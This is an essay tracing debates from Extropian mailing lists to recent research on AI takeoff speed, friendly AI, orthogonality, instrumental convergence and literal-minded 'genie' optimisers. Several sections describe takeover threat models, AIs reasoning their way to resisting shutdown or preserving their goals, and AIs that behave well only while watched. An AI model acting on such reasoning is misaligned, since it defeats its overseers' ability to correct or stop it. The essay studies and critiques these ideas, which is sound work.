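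In December 2001, a remark about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model" prompted Jones (2001) to propose, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, that the list try to derive equations for the alternatives. He suspected that the true growth equation contained terms nobody knew about, because they had always been zero at historical rates of growth. For example, some AIs might turn against further progress, as some humans do, and try to stop the others. The result could be a soft takeoff, or several failed "Spikelets" before the real one.

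### The company that would take over the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the argument on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. The book opens with a puzzle for investors. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The puzzle is what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

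Hanson thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate video conferencing, email and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs that improves itself and takes over the world should be plausible if UberTool isn't.

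Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared most about "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and about how steeply the gains then build up. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with good tools do.

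Hanson also asked how far one competitor could get ahead of the rest, a question that had received little attention in 1998. He listed factors that widen the gap, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and factors that narrow it, such as information leaks and shared standards. He believed that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list. If the gap between competitors stayed small, AI as a whole could run away from humanity without any one AI running away from the others. People would still need to prepare, but for a different outcome.

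Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the debate became famous among transhumanists. But Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the case for gradual change in 2018, while still giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also offered something like what Hanson had wanted from Vinge by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

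### The number the arguments depend on

In the simplest useful version of the loop, AIs do the research that improves their own software. Let A be the quality of that software, measured so that doubling A doubles the research the AIs do per day, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that A grows as R^r, so each doubling of R multiplies A by 2^r. R then grows at the rate A.

Each doubling of A takes more research than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1/r). But the AIs now work twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is the same as 2^((1−r)/r). Everything depends on r:

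| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 2.16 times | 1.08 times | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 1.88 times | 0.94 times | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory software becomes infinitely good within a finite time (about 3.4 years from the start if r is 2). In practice it would hit some limit first. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

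Several of the forum arguments are claims about r. Sullivan's loop, which is exponential but not explosive, has r equal to 1. When Hanson asked why abilities should grow faster than problems get harder, he was in effect asking why anyone should think r is above 1. It was a good question, but his evidence didn't answer it. He showed that people try the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. The second column of the table shows that this is true at every value of r, including 2. Whether r is above 1 depends on how much more work each improvement takes.

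Yudkowsky's chip scenario errs in the other direction. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, then every doubling takes the same amount of research. No value of r gives that result, however large. The scenario assumes that ideas never get harder to find, and so does an equation for technological growth that he sent Hanson later the same month.

His claim that the curve must be "either flat or sharp" is true in the very long run but misleading about any period that people would care about. Software becomes a thousand times better in about fourteen and a half years if r is 0.9, and in just under eight if r is 1.1. The first curve will eventually flatten and the second shoot up, but someone living through either would mostly notice very fast change.

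Yudkowsky expected a cleverer AI to draw up new lists, which amounts to claiming that r stays high as the AI improves, whereas the bottlenecks are places where r falls. In his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers based his argument for an intelligence explosion on a related assumption, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He recognised that the assumption could fail if, say, each gain were only half the size of the last.

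In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on investment and say which past observations would prove it wrong. The observations he had in mind came from the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the improvement of chess programs, which people had been using as loose analogies. Hanson had asked him for something similar fifteen years earlier.

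Some of the old objections have nothing to do with r. Burkhead's was about wages, and Atkins's was about consent. The gap between competitors depends on who gets to use the research.

### What the number might be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version of the model. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else slows the loop. In their model, progress accelerates by itself only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research (r), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. The simple model sets the last two to 1.

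They show that r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency means how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, and estimates of its growth differ widely. Among those that Cunningham and colleagues collect, one is threefold a year for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and two others are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process. Another is only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Meanwhile, the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

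If research effort triples every year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency makes r exactly 1, a tenfold gain makes it about 2.1, and a 1.5-fold gain makes it about 0.4. These values cover nearly the whole range of the table, from a slowdown to a runaway. The calculation also ignores the computing power that companies use to run AIs as researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

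Economists have evidence on Hanson's question about hardware researchers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, they have found that steady progress takes an ever-growing research effort. In a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that software, too, would not accelerate without additional feedback. So Hanson was right that ideas get harder to find. But these findings concern research whose workforce doesn't grow because of its own discoveries, so they don't show what happens when better software also means more and better researchers.

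The need for experiments could also slow a self-improving machine. Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that a superfast mind would still have to run them and wait for the results. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a product. If clever ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments, AI can keep improving itself without more chips. If they can't, even a million brilliant AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is true by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their results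 were inconclusive.

The loop could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that one, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think some are likely. They closely resemble Yudkowsky's breakthroughs and bottlenecks. AI might also improve rapidly at the narrow skills that AI research needs, but much more slowly at the rest of what people do for a living.

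On the other hand, better AI brings in money that can buy more chips. This feedback loop includes the wider economy, as Hanson always said it should, and could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to be slower.

Cunningham and colleagues then tentatively estimate how close AI is to running away. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own) arrived, the real figure seems to have been about 9 per cent, judging by how much engineers say AI speeds up their work. On those figures, there is no runaway yet. But the 9 per cent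 is a rough estimate based on people's reports of their own productivity, and the researchers think it has been rising. They don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

### The coder drone in 2026

Something close to Yudkowsky's drone now exists. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software. This is one company's figure about its own product, so it doesn't show that Claude can outprogram the human race, but in 1999 it would have sounded closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than to Burkhead's. Customers pay Anthropic, and Claude receives no salary.

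The runaway that Yudkowsky expected to come with it has not arrived. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of research. If it took up 40 per cent of a project and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent would take as long as before. To double the pace, AI would also have to do some of the architect's and foreman's work, which Yudkowsky had said his drone could do without.

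## Would a more intelligent machine be kinder?

Some Extropians expected a machine much smarter than people to be wiser too, and therefore kind to us. They argued about this for most of September 2000 in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" The debate went badly for this view, but the arguments against it also had gaps, and philosophers and computer scientists were still working on them 25 years later.

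### The hope

On 5 September a poster called Zero Powers wrote that he could see why people would want a friendly AI, but not why the AI would want to be friendly. He wasn't afraid of malice, but thought that in the AI's place he would find human problems "puny" and go off to explore.

Brent Allsop replied the same day by imagining that a pack of dogs had created us. He thought we would want to give the dogs better colour vision and learn from them what smells are like. He added that 0.1 per cent of a billion is much more than 1 per cent of ten, so a machine with growing powers could spend a shrinking share of them on us and still help us more every year. This assumes that the machine would use that share to help us, rather than to control us as people control pests.

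J. R. Molloy put the hope most directly on 26 September, when he wrote, "With its greater intelligence will come greater compassion." He cited the spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti for the view that fully mature intelligence doesn't exist without compassion. That makes the claim true by definition, so it can't help predict how a machine would behave. A machine that designed brilliant weapons and felt nothing for us would not be intelligent in Krishnamurti's sense, but it would be just as dangerous. Earlier in the month, Molloy had offered some evidence that the most intelligent animals are usually the most cooperative and that dangerous criminals are rarely cleverer than average. Even if he was right, this wouldn't show that intelligence produces compassion, because clever people have the same basic emotions as everyone else and often have easier ways than crime to make a living.

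Molloy's idea of a good outcome was also alarming. On 8 September Molloy wrote that the extinction of all life on Earth would be worthwhile if it guaranteed the arrival of something so wonderful that it caused the extinction as a side effect.

Atkins, who had doubts about fast routes to the Singularity, considered two reasons why a superintelligence might care about us: we are conscious too, and we would be its creators. She replied to both, "Go tell it to the chimps." The remaining hope was that hyper-intelligence naturally leads to a "huge heart", but she admitted that nobody had worked out why it should.

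### Ants and spare parts

Eugene Leitl argued on 6 September that selfish agents cooperate only if they meet repeatedly, recognise each other and gain measurably from their dealings. He thought a superintelligence would not meet the last condition, because it would gain no more from us than we gain from an ant colony three streets away. We would be either its enemies or insignificant to it, and he wrote, "These are not good odds." His argument does not apply to a machine that already wanted to help us, because it would need no reward for doing so.

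Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be unfriendly, since killing several billion people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky answered on 7 September that it would have no such motive. He worried that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would use us for "spare parts".

Leitl also feared competition, and on 27 September predicted that the first AI loose on the network would spread altered copies of itself faster than anyone could add computers. The copies would compete for space, and the less fit would die. Those that took the most space would become the most common, even if none of them planned to seize power, so an AI that began kind could have unkind descendants.

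### Raising a machine among people

Michael Lorrey expected the AI to have something like a childhood. It would realise that it owed its existence to people and still needed them, learn how markets work, and help us in exchange for processing power and autonomy. Later that month, Lorrey recommended raising it as good parents raise children, with rewards, some punishment and a good example.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Does a parental model work for having A.I. that can be trusted?*, had already rejected this idea because parenting relies on human emotions that an AI would not have. He now objected that Lorrey had not explained where the machine's desire for independence would come from, and called the part about markets "seriously over-anthropomorphic". Another poster, xgl, said that even our self-interest comes from evolution.

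Lorrey answered that the first AI would be strongly human, since all its information would come from human civilisation. He also said that programmers hate writing from scratch what they can copy. His prediction describes the language models of the 2020s, which learn from human writing and then from rewards, better than anything Yudkowsky wrote in the thread. But human civilisation offers bad examples too. Zero Powers asked whether anyone could teach a machine friendship without teaching it about enmity, or teach it to return favours without suggesting that it could cheat.

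Molloy proposed instead that developers breed AIs, copying them by the million, letting the friendliest reproduce and terminating the rest, until the survivors were more trustworthy than any human. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee their behaviour in every possible situation. "Socialize a god," he wrote. Molloy had "a better idea: Let a million gods socialize us." Leitl's question was the better contribution, because breeders can remove only the AIs they catch misbehaving, so they would also select for any that behaved well only while someone was watching.

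Atkins preferred to improve people gradually with hardware and software, so that whatever surpassed us would probably care about humanity. Leitl thought researchers would breed an AI from scratch before these improvements got very far.

The wish to give machines human motives has persisted. *Why "Friendly AI" Won't Work*, an essay on *Robot Ethics*, recommends building robots with a nature like ours and treating them as equals so that they develop an ethics like ours, though it acknowledges that this guarantees nothing. In November 2025 Keith Henson told the Extropians' later list that he had made the AI in one of his stories seek the good opinion of humans and other AIs, and asked how that could go wrong. One risk is that an AI could also win good opinions through flattery and concealment. Henson was forwarding Drexler's newsletter *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which begins by pointing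 out that every intelligence we have known arose through biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about other intelligences.

### Yudkowsky gives ground

Yudkowsky once shared this hope. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he reasoned that if life has an objective meaning, a superintelligence will be better than humans at finding it and will act on it. If life has no meaning, he thought, nothing we do matters, so we can ignore that case. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence as soon as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technology and resources he thought this would take.

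Both halves of the argument fail. A machine could discover what is right and not care about doing it. And even if nothing is objectively right, people still have plenty to lose, because they don't want to be killed.

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had begun to repair the second half. On September 5 he wrote that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, which seemed to him the default, a superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do". One reader, xgl, had told the list that Yudkowsky's AI would act only on what was objectively right, and posted a correction three days later.

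A machine with no goals has no reason to obey us. Yudkowsky repeatedly told other posters that desires don't appear in software by themselves, and that applies to the desire to obey too. He later said that friendliness would be in the AI "Because the programming team put it there."

Yudkowsky wrote on 6 September that if there is an objective morality, the AI will discard the programmers' initial suggestions anyway. Zero Powers replied that this was "pretty much conceding" that people would have little assurance of a friendly AI. Zero Powers was right, because Yudkowsky was still willing to let the machine overrule us if it found something better.

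### What "Creating Friendly AI" proposed

The following June, Yudkowsky (2001) published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design of nearly book length. He ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a self-improving machine would outgrow them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

The AI would have one ultimate goal, Friendliness, and would value everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to it. The AI would treat what its programmers said about Friendliness as evidence about a goal it didn't fully know, not as a final definition. If they later said they had made a mistake, that would be more evidence. An AI whose goal is a fixed text has a reason to resist such a correction, because it would then stop pursuing its current goal.

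The AI Yudkowsky wanted would also ask why its programmers had said what they did. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters say right and the Sinisters say left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. If a Dexter programmer told a rigid AI that traffic belongs on the right, it would keep traffic there for ever. Yudkowsky's AI would trace the instruction back to the wish to save lives, and would switch sides if the left proved safer. It would likewise examine its own code as the work of people who could have made errors.

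Yudkowsky added several backup safeguards. The AI would refuse certain acts, such as killing, even when its reasoning seemed to support them. It would test its judgement by simulating versions of itself with false beliefs or faulty hardware. It would also have a way to hold back if its self-improvement suddenly sped up.

When Zero Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time, Yudkowsky said that "Zero *nonrecoverable* errors should be doable." He argued that the programmers could correct the AI while it was stupid, and that it could recognise errors itself once it was smart. The period in between is dangerous because the AI may be too clever for the programmers to correct and not yet wise enough to correct itself. Even a very smart AI will fix a flaw in its goals only if those goals give it a reason to.

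This became an issue in May 2003, when Hibbard criticised the design. Durant (2003) wrote to him in its defence that nobody can think of everything in advance, so we must build a mind that does the right thing whatever happens. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from values, in a reply linked from his *SIAI critique*. Hibbard had the stronger argument. Suppose the Dexter programmer cared partly about lives and partly about his party. The AI could learn both facts by studying him, but it would need some value of its own to decide to keep the concern for lives. Yudkowsky's design could therefore cope with programmers' mistakes about particular actions, but not with mistakes in the standards they gave it for judging actions.

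Yudkowsky renounced his earlier view in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008. One of them, "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", recalls that he had taken up Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case there was no objective morality, and had then given way gradually without admitting that he had been wrong. His posts from 2000 support this account. He had also come to think that no argument could persuade every possible mind. He wrote that June in "No Universally Compelling Arguments" that for any argument that moves one mind, somebody could in principle build another mind that hears it and does the opposite. A superintelligence might therefore understand our best moral arguments perfectly without being moved by them.

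### Could reason supply the goals?

In the 2000 thread, Yudkowsky said that minds in general need no pleasure or curiosity: "Just goals and the ability to model reality are enough." Bostrom developed the idea in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" as the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.

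The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't imply that dangerous ones are likely. Still, it matters how easily people could build one. When the economist Bryan Caplan discussed such claims on Econlib (2016), a commenter called John complained that Caplan had quickly agreed with a claim that seemed to imply dangerous AIs would be easy to build by accident. If so, John said, people could produce a dangerous AI without a malevolent government.

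Some moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, expect reason to narrow the range of goals an intelligent machine would have. For that to happen, a superintelligence would also have to discover these facts and be moved to act by the discovery. This last step usually draws on Kant, who held that morality binds every rational being. Chalmers acknowledged in his 2010 paper that if Kant was right, a more intelligent machine might also be more moral.

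Bostrom replied that a machine could lack whatever kind of rationality responds to moral facts and still be superb at planning, the skill that would make it dangerous. In a 2021 paper, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument for this danger uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They argued that the claim that a machine could take over relies on general intelligence, which would include thinking about whether one's goals are any good, whereas orthogonality is plausible only for the narrower skill of pursuing goals.

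Their criticism applies to anyone who says a superintelligence can do everything people can, yet treats it as unable to reflect on its goals. But a machine could reflect on its goal, explain convincingly why the goal is worthless, and still pursue it, unless something in its design made it act on that conclusion. And Good's loop requires only skill at designing machines, which is closer to Bostrom's sense of "intelligence."

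Even if moral realism were true, it might not reassure us, because the moral facts might favour replacing us with happier creatures. On the first day of the thread, xgl had said that even if such a mind was humanity's best option, he would approach it "with fear and trembling".

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Even if self-interest is a product of evolution, as xgl had said, a machine without it could still have a reason to defend itself. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, explained why in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). A robot whose only goal is to win at chess will win fewer games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire computers and money, which can help it win, and to keep its goal from changing, since it would win less if it had a different one. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present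 unless designers counteracted them.

Bostrom's 2012 paper named the idea instrumental convergence. Many different final goals would give a machine reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, including surviving, preserving its goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and gaining resources. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, gives the example of a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. To do so, it would seek to use the resources we depend on.

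Minsky had made nearly the same point in 2000. That October, Yudkowsky reported him as saying that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, another such problem, might wipe us out to stop us interfering. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Minsky hadn't made much progress, and dismissed him "unless something new pops up". Yudkowsky's own design work routinely dealt with machines whose intermediate goals override their real ones, which partly excuses his reaction, but Minsky's AI would be pursuing its real goal.

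The Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* describes an old fear that a self-improving AI might remove its own conscience. If the AI really cared about following its conscience, the drive to preserve its goals would give it a reason to keep that conscience, just as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing. Unfortunately, an AI with a bad goal would have the same reason to keep that goal.

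In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a version of instrumental convergence in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". In their mathematical model, an agent moves between states of a small artificial world, and each state has a reward. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose the agent makes one choice. It can shut down, or it can carry on and then pick any of k other end states, and only the reward at the end counts. Draw a reward for each of the k + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Nothing distinguishes shutdown from the others before the draw, so each state has the same chance, 1/(k + 1), of getting the highest reward. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown with probability

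1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

If each possible outcome is equally likely to be the best one for an agent's goal, the chance that the agent does better by avoiding shutdown is 50 per cent with one alternative to shutdown, 90 per cent with nine and 99 per cent with 99. Avoiding shutdown is usually better because it keeps every other outcome open, even though the agent has no fear of death or wish for power.

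Turner and colleagues' theorems cover much more complicated worlds and rely on symmetry rather than independent draws. If shutdown is best under some assignment of rewards, swapping its reward with that of any of the k other end states makes carrying on best. There are k such swaps, so across all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, carrying on is best k times as often as shutdown.

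### What the theorem leaves out

The result depends on treating shutdown like every other option. Suppose the designers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9, while each of the other rewards is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With nine alternatives, shutdown is now best about 39 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 9) instead of 10 per cent. With fifty, it is best only about once in 200 draws. If the designers set the reward at 2, shutdown is always best, but the agent would then switch itself off at once and be useless. The designers' choices can therefore overturn the result completely, but if they give shutdown only a modest advantage, it may still rarely be the best option when there are many alternatives.

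The philosopher David Thorstad argued in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024) that power-seeking theorems do not establish that AI systems will disempower humanity. Power can be useful for a goal without the agent pursuing it, and an agent can pursue some power without taking enough to ruin us, just as most people who want more money because it is useful don't steal to get it.

Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well and keeping the versions they like, rather than by drawing a goal at random and computing the best policy for it. A post to the Extropians' later list, *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea* (2007), predicted something like this. It argued that AI would have to become more useful to people at each step, so asking whether it would be Friendly was like asking whether it would be "bearded or clean-shaven". That is too confident,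 because a system can be useful at every step its makers check and still do harm in a situation they never tried. But this training process is a good reason not to read k/(k + 1) as the chance that a trained system will resist shutdown, and Turner has objected to people using his theorem that way.

A defender of the theorem can reasonably argue that training will sometimes produce unintended goals, and that if these are spread widely over the possible goals, most of them will favour staying switched on. But only experiments on trained systems can show how they are spread.

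In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepted the assumption of random goals and used decision theory to study how an agent with such goals would act. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He found no such general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

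The shutdown example is an extreme case of the tendency to keep more options open, because shutdown leaves the agent none. In most decisions, the alternatives differ less in how many options they leave. A machine deciding whether to fight people or trade with them would have to work out which leaves it more options, and fighting could easily leave fewer if it might lose. Reeves had pointed out in 2000 that exterminating several billion people would be a lot of work. Leitl would have answered that it depends on how far ahead the machine is, because a machine far enough ahead would have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with an ant colony.

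## What is the genie argument?

The genie argument is that a powerful optimiser (a system that searches for whatever best meets a stated goal) will fulfil the wording of an incomplete wish, sacrificing whatever the wisher left out. A machine could therefore be dangerous without having strange goals of its own, because its makers might give it a goal, as Good advised, and state it badly. People told this story about magic, and then about machines, long before the forums existed.

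### Wish tales

Wiener drew the comparison in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), cites three tales. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and it carries so much that he nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200 as a consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. In the third tale, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman frees an imprisoned genie and learns that it has vowed to kill him.

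The fisherman's story doesn't fit Wiener's description of all three as stories of literal-minded magic. The genie means the fisherman harm before he has asked for anything, so better wording would not have helped. The broom and the paw are closer to machines because neither is hostile to its user. The broom does far too much of what the boy wanted, and the paw delivers exactly the right sum in a way the father would never have accepted.

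Jack Williamson had already written a version with machines in his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". As Muehlhauser summarises it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a race of machines follows a rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". To keep people safe, the machines interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser calls this "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The rule is much better than a wish for £200, since it covers both obedience and safety, but it omits freedom and doesn't specify what the machines should do when obeying people conflicts with guarding them.

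People didn't always use the word "genie" as a warning. When Burkhead attacked the idea of genies in 1999, he meant AIs that would work for free, which he thought nobody could deliver.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener gave two examples of machines that might behave like the broom. The first was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The second was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the country's survival.

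Norbert Wiener was most worried about machines that act too fast for us to correct. He compared their operators to people with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. Operators might likewise have an off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. He was referring to such machines when he warned that their purpose had better be the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

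Wiener's example of a machine that escapes its maker's control was a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He said that a machine has no will, and that unless it malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

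This was an odd thing for Samuel to say, because his own paper on checkers had reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its programmer. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without telling it how much weight to give them. He could fairly answer that he had put in the learning procedure. But then "what has been put in" includes consequences that the programmer can't foresee, and Wiener feared exactly those. The factory owner put in the goal of making bottles, and the mountain of unsaleable stock follows from that goal by rules he approved.

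Samuel's reply is therefore a good answer to people who expect machines to develop a will of their own, but it doesn't address the danger of a machine that does as it is told. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He held the same view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw little harm in computers. Samuel regretted that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

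In the 1952 paper, Wiener had written that the machines were dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel read this as complacency, but it also describes the bottle factory rather well. Samuel thought Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain severely limited. They had since become far more capable, and in a covering letter Samuel admitted that this would probably have made Wiener's obsession much worse. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, as Samuel said, but none could yet search widely enough to seriously test the genie argument.

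The comparison with magic became common. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune* magazine, began with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Yudkowsky's well-known version of the argument doesn't mention Wiener. In 2013, a LessWrong contributor was "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the site's discussions, according to the post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*.

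### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a genie with no mind, so that nobody could suspect it of being stupid or spiteful. This genie, the Outcome Pump, is a small time machine that resets time unless the outcome its user specified occurs. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The pump can't violate the laws of physics, and it breaks down before producing an outcome that is too unlikely.

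Users can also make some outcomes likelier than others by giving each one its own chance of a reset. Write P(x) for the ordinary probability of an outcome x, and r(x) for the probability that the pump resets time if x happens. On any one run, the future ends in x and escapes a reset with probability P(x) × (1 − r(x)). If R is the overall chance of a reset on each run, x might come about on the first run, or on the second after one reset, or on the third after two, and so on. Adding these up gives

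P(x) × (1 − r(x)) × (1 + R + R² + …) = P(x) × (1 − r(x)) ÷ (1 − R).

Since 1 − R is the same for every outcome, the new probability of an outcome is proportional to its old probability times one minus its reset probability. (In the story, physicists think that the futures with resets never happen at all, but the odds are the same.)

Yudkowsky's own example was a fair coin with a 99 per cent chance of a reset on heads and a 1 per cent chance on tails. The probability of heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds are 99 to 1 for tails, as he wrote.

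He also described a mysterious machine that dispenses money. Suppose the pump has a 99.999999 per cent chance of resetting if the machine dispenses $10 and a 99.99999 per cent chance if it dispenses $100. The two figures are almost identical, but $10 avoids a reset once in 100 million times and $100 once in 10 million, so the pump multiplies the odds in favour of $100 by ten. If the user continues the pattern to larger sums, the pump will favour the largest sum available, even if the user doesn't know what it is.

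In the thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. You show it a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air and far from the centre, so a reset is unlikely.

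Yudkowsky gave no figures for the fire, but invented ones can show how the pump could produce this result. Suppose that without the pump your mother has a 10 per cent chance of rescue and a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an explosion, and that otherwise she stays inside. The chance of avoiding a reset rises tenfold for every 20 metres between her and the centre on a gentle setting, and for every 10 metres on a strong one.

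| Outcome | Distance from centre | Without the pump | Gentle setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 10 metres | 90% | 47% | 0.1% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 30 metres | 10% | 52% | 1% |
| An explosion throws her out | 100 metres | 0.0001% | 1.6% | 99% |

On the gentle setting, a crude wish raises her chance of rescue from 10 to 52 per cent. On the strong setting, the same wish almost certainly kills her. Someone who had tried the wish only on the gentle setting would probably recommend it.

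### Patches and the regret button

The obvious fix is to forbid explosions, so in Yudkowsky's story you tell the pump to reset time whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. Your mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The fall is a different kind of failure from the explosion. It doesn't take her very far, so an extremely high score can't explain it. The wish doesn't distinguish between a dead woman outside the building and a live one, and in a fire a fall may be more likely than a rescue. Turning down the pump makes the explosion less likely, but it doesn't favor a rescue over a fall.

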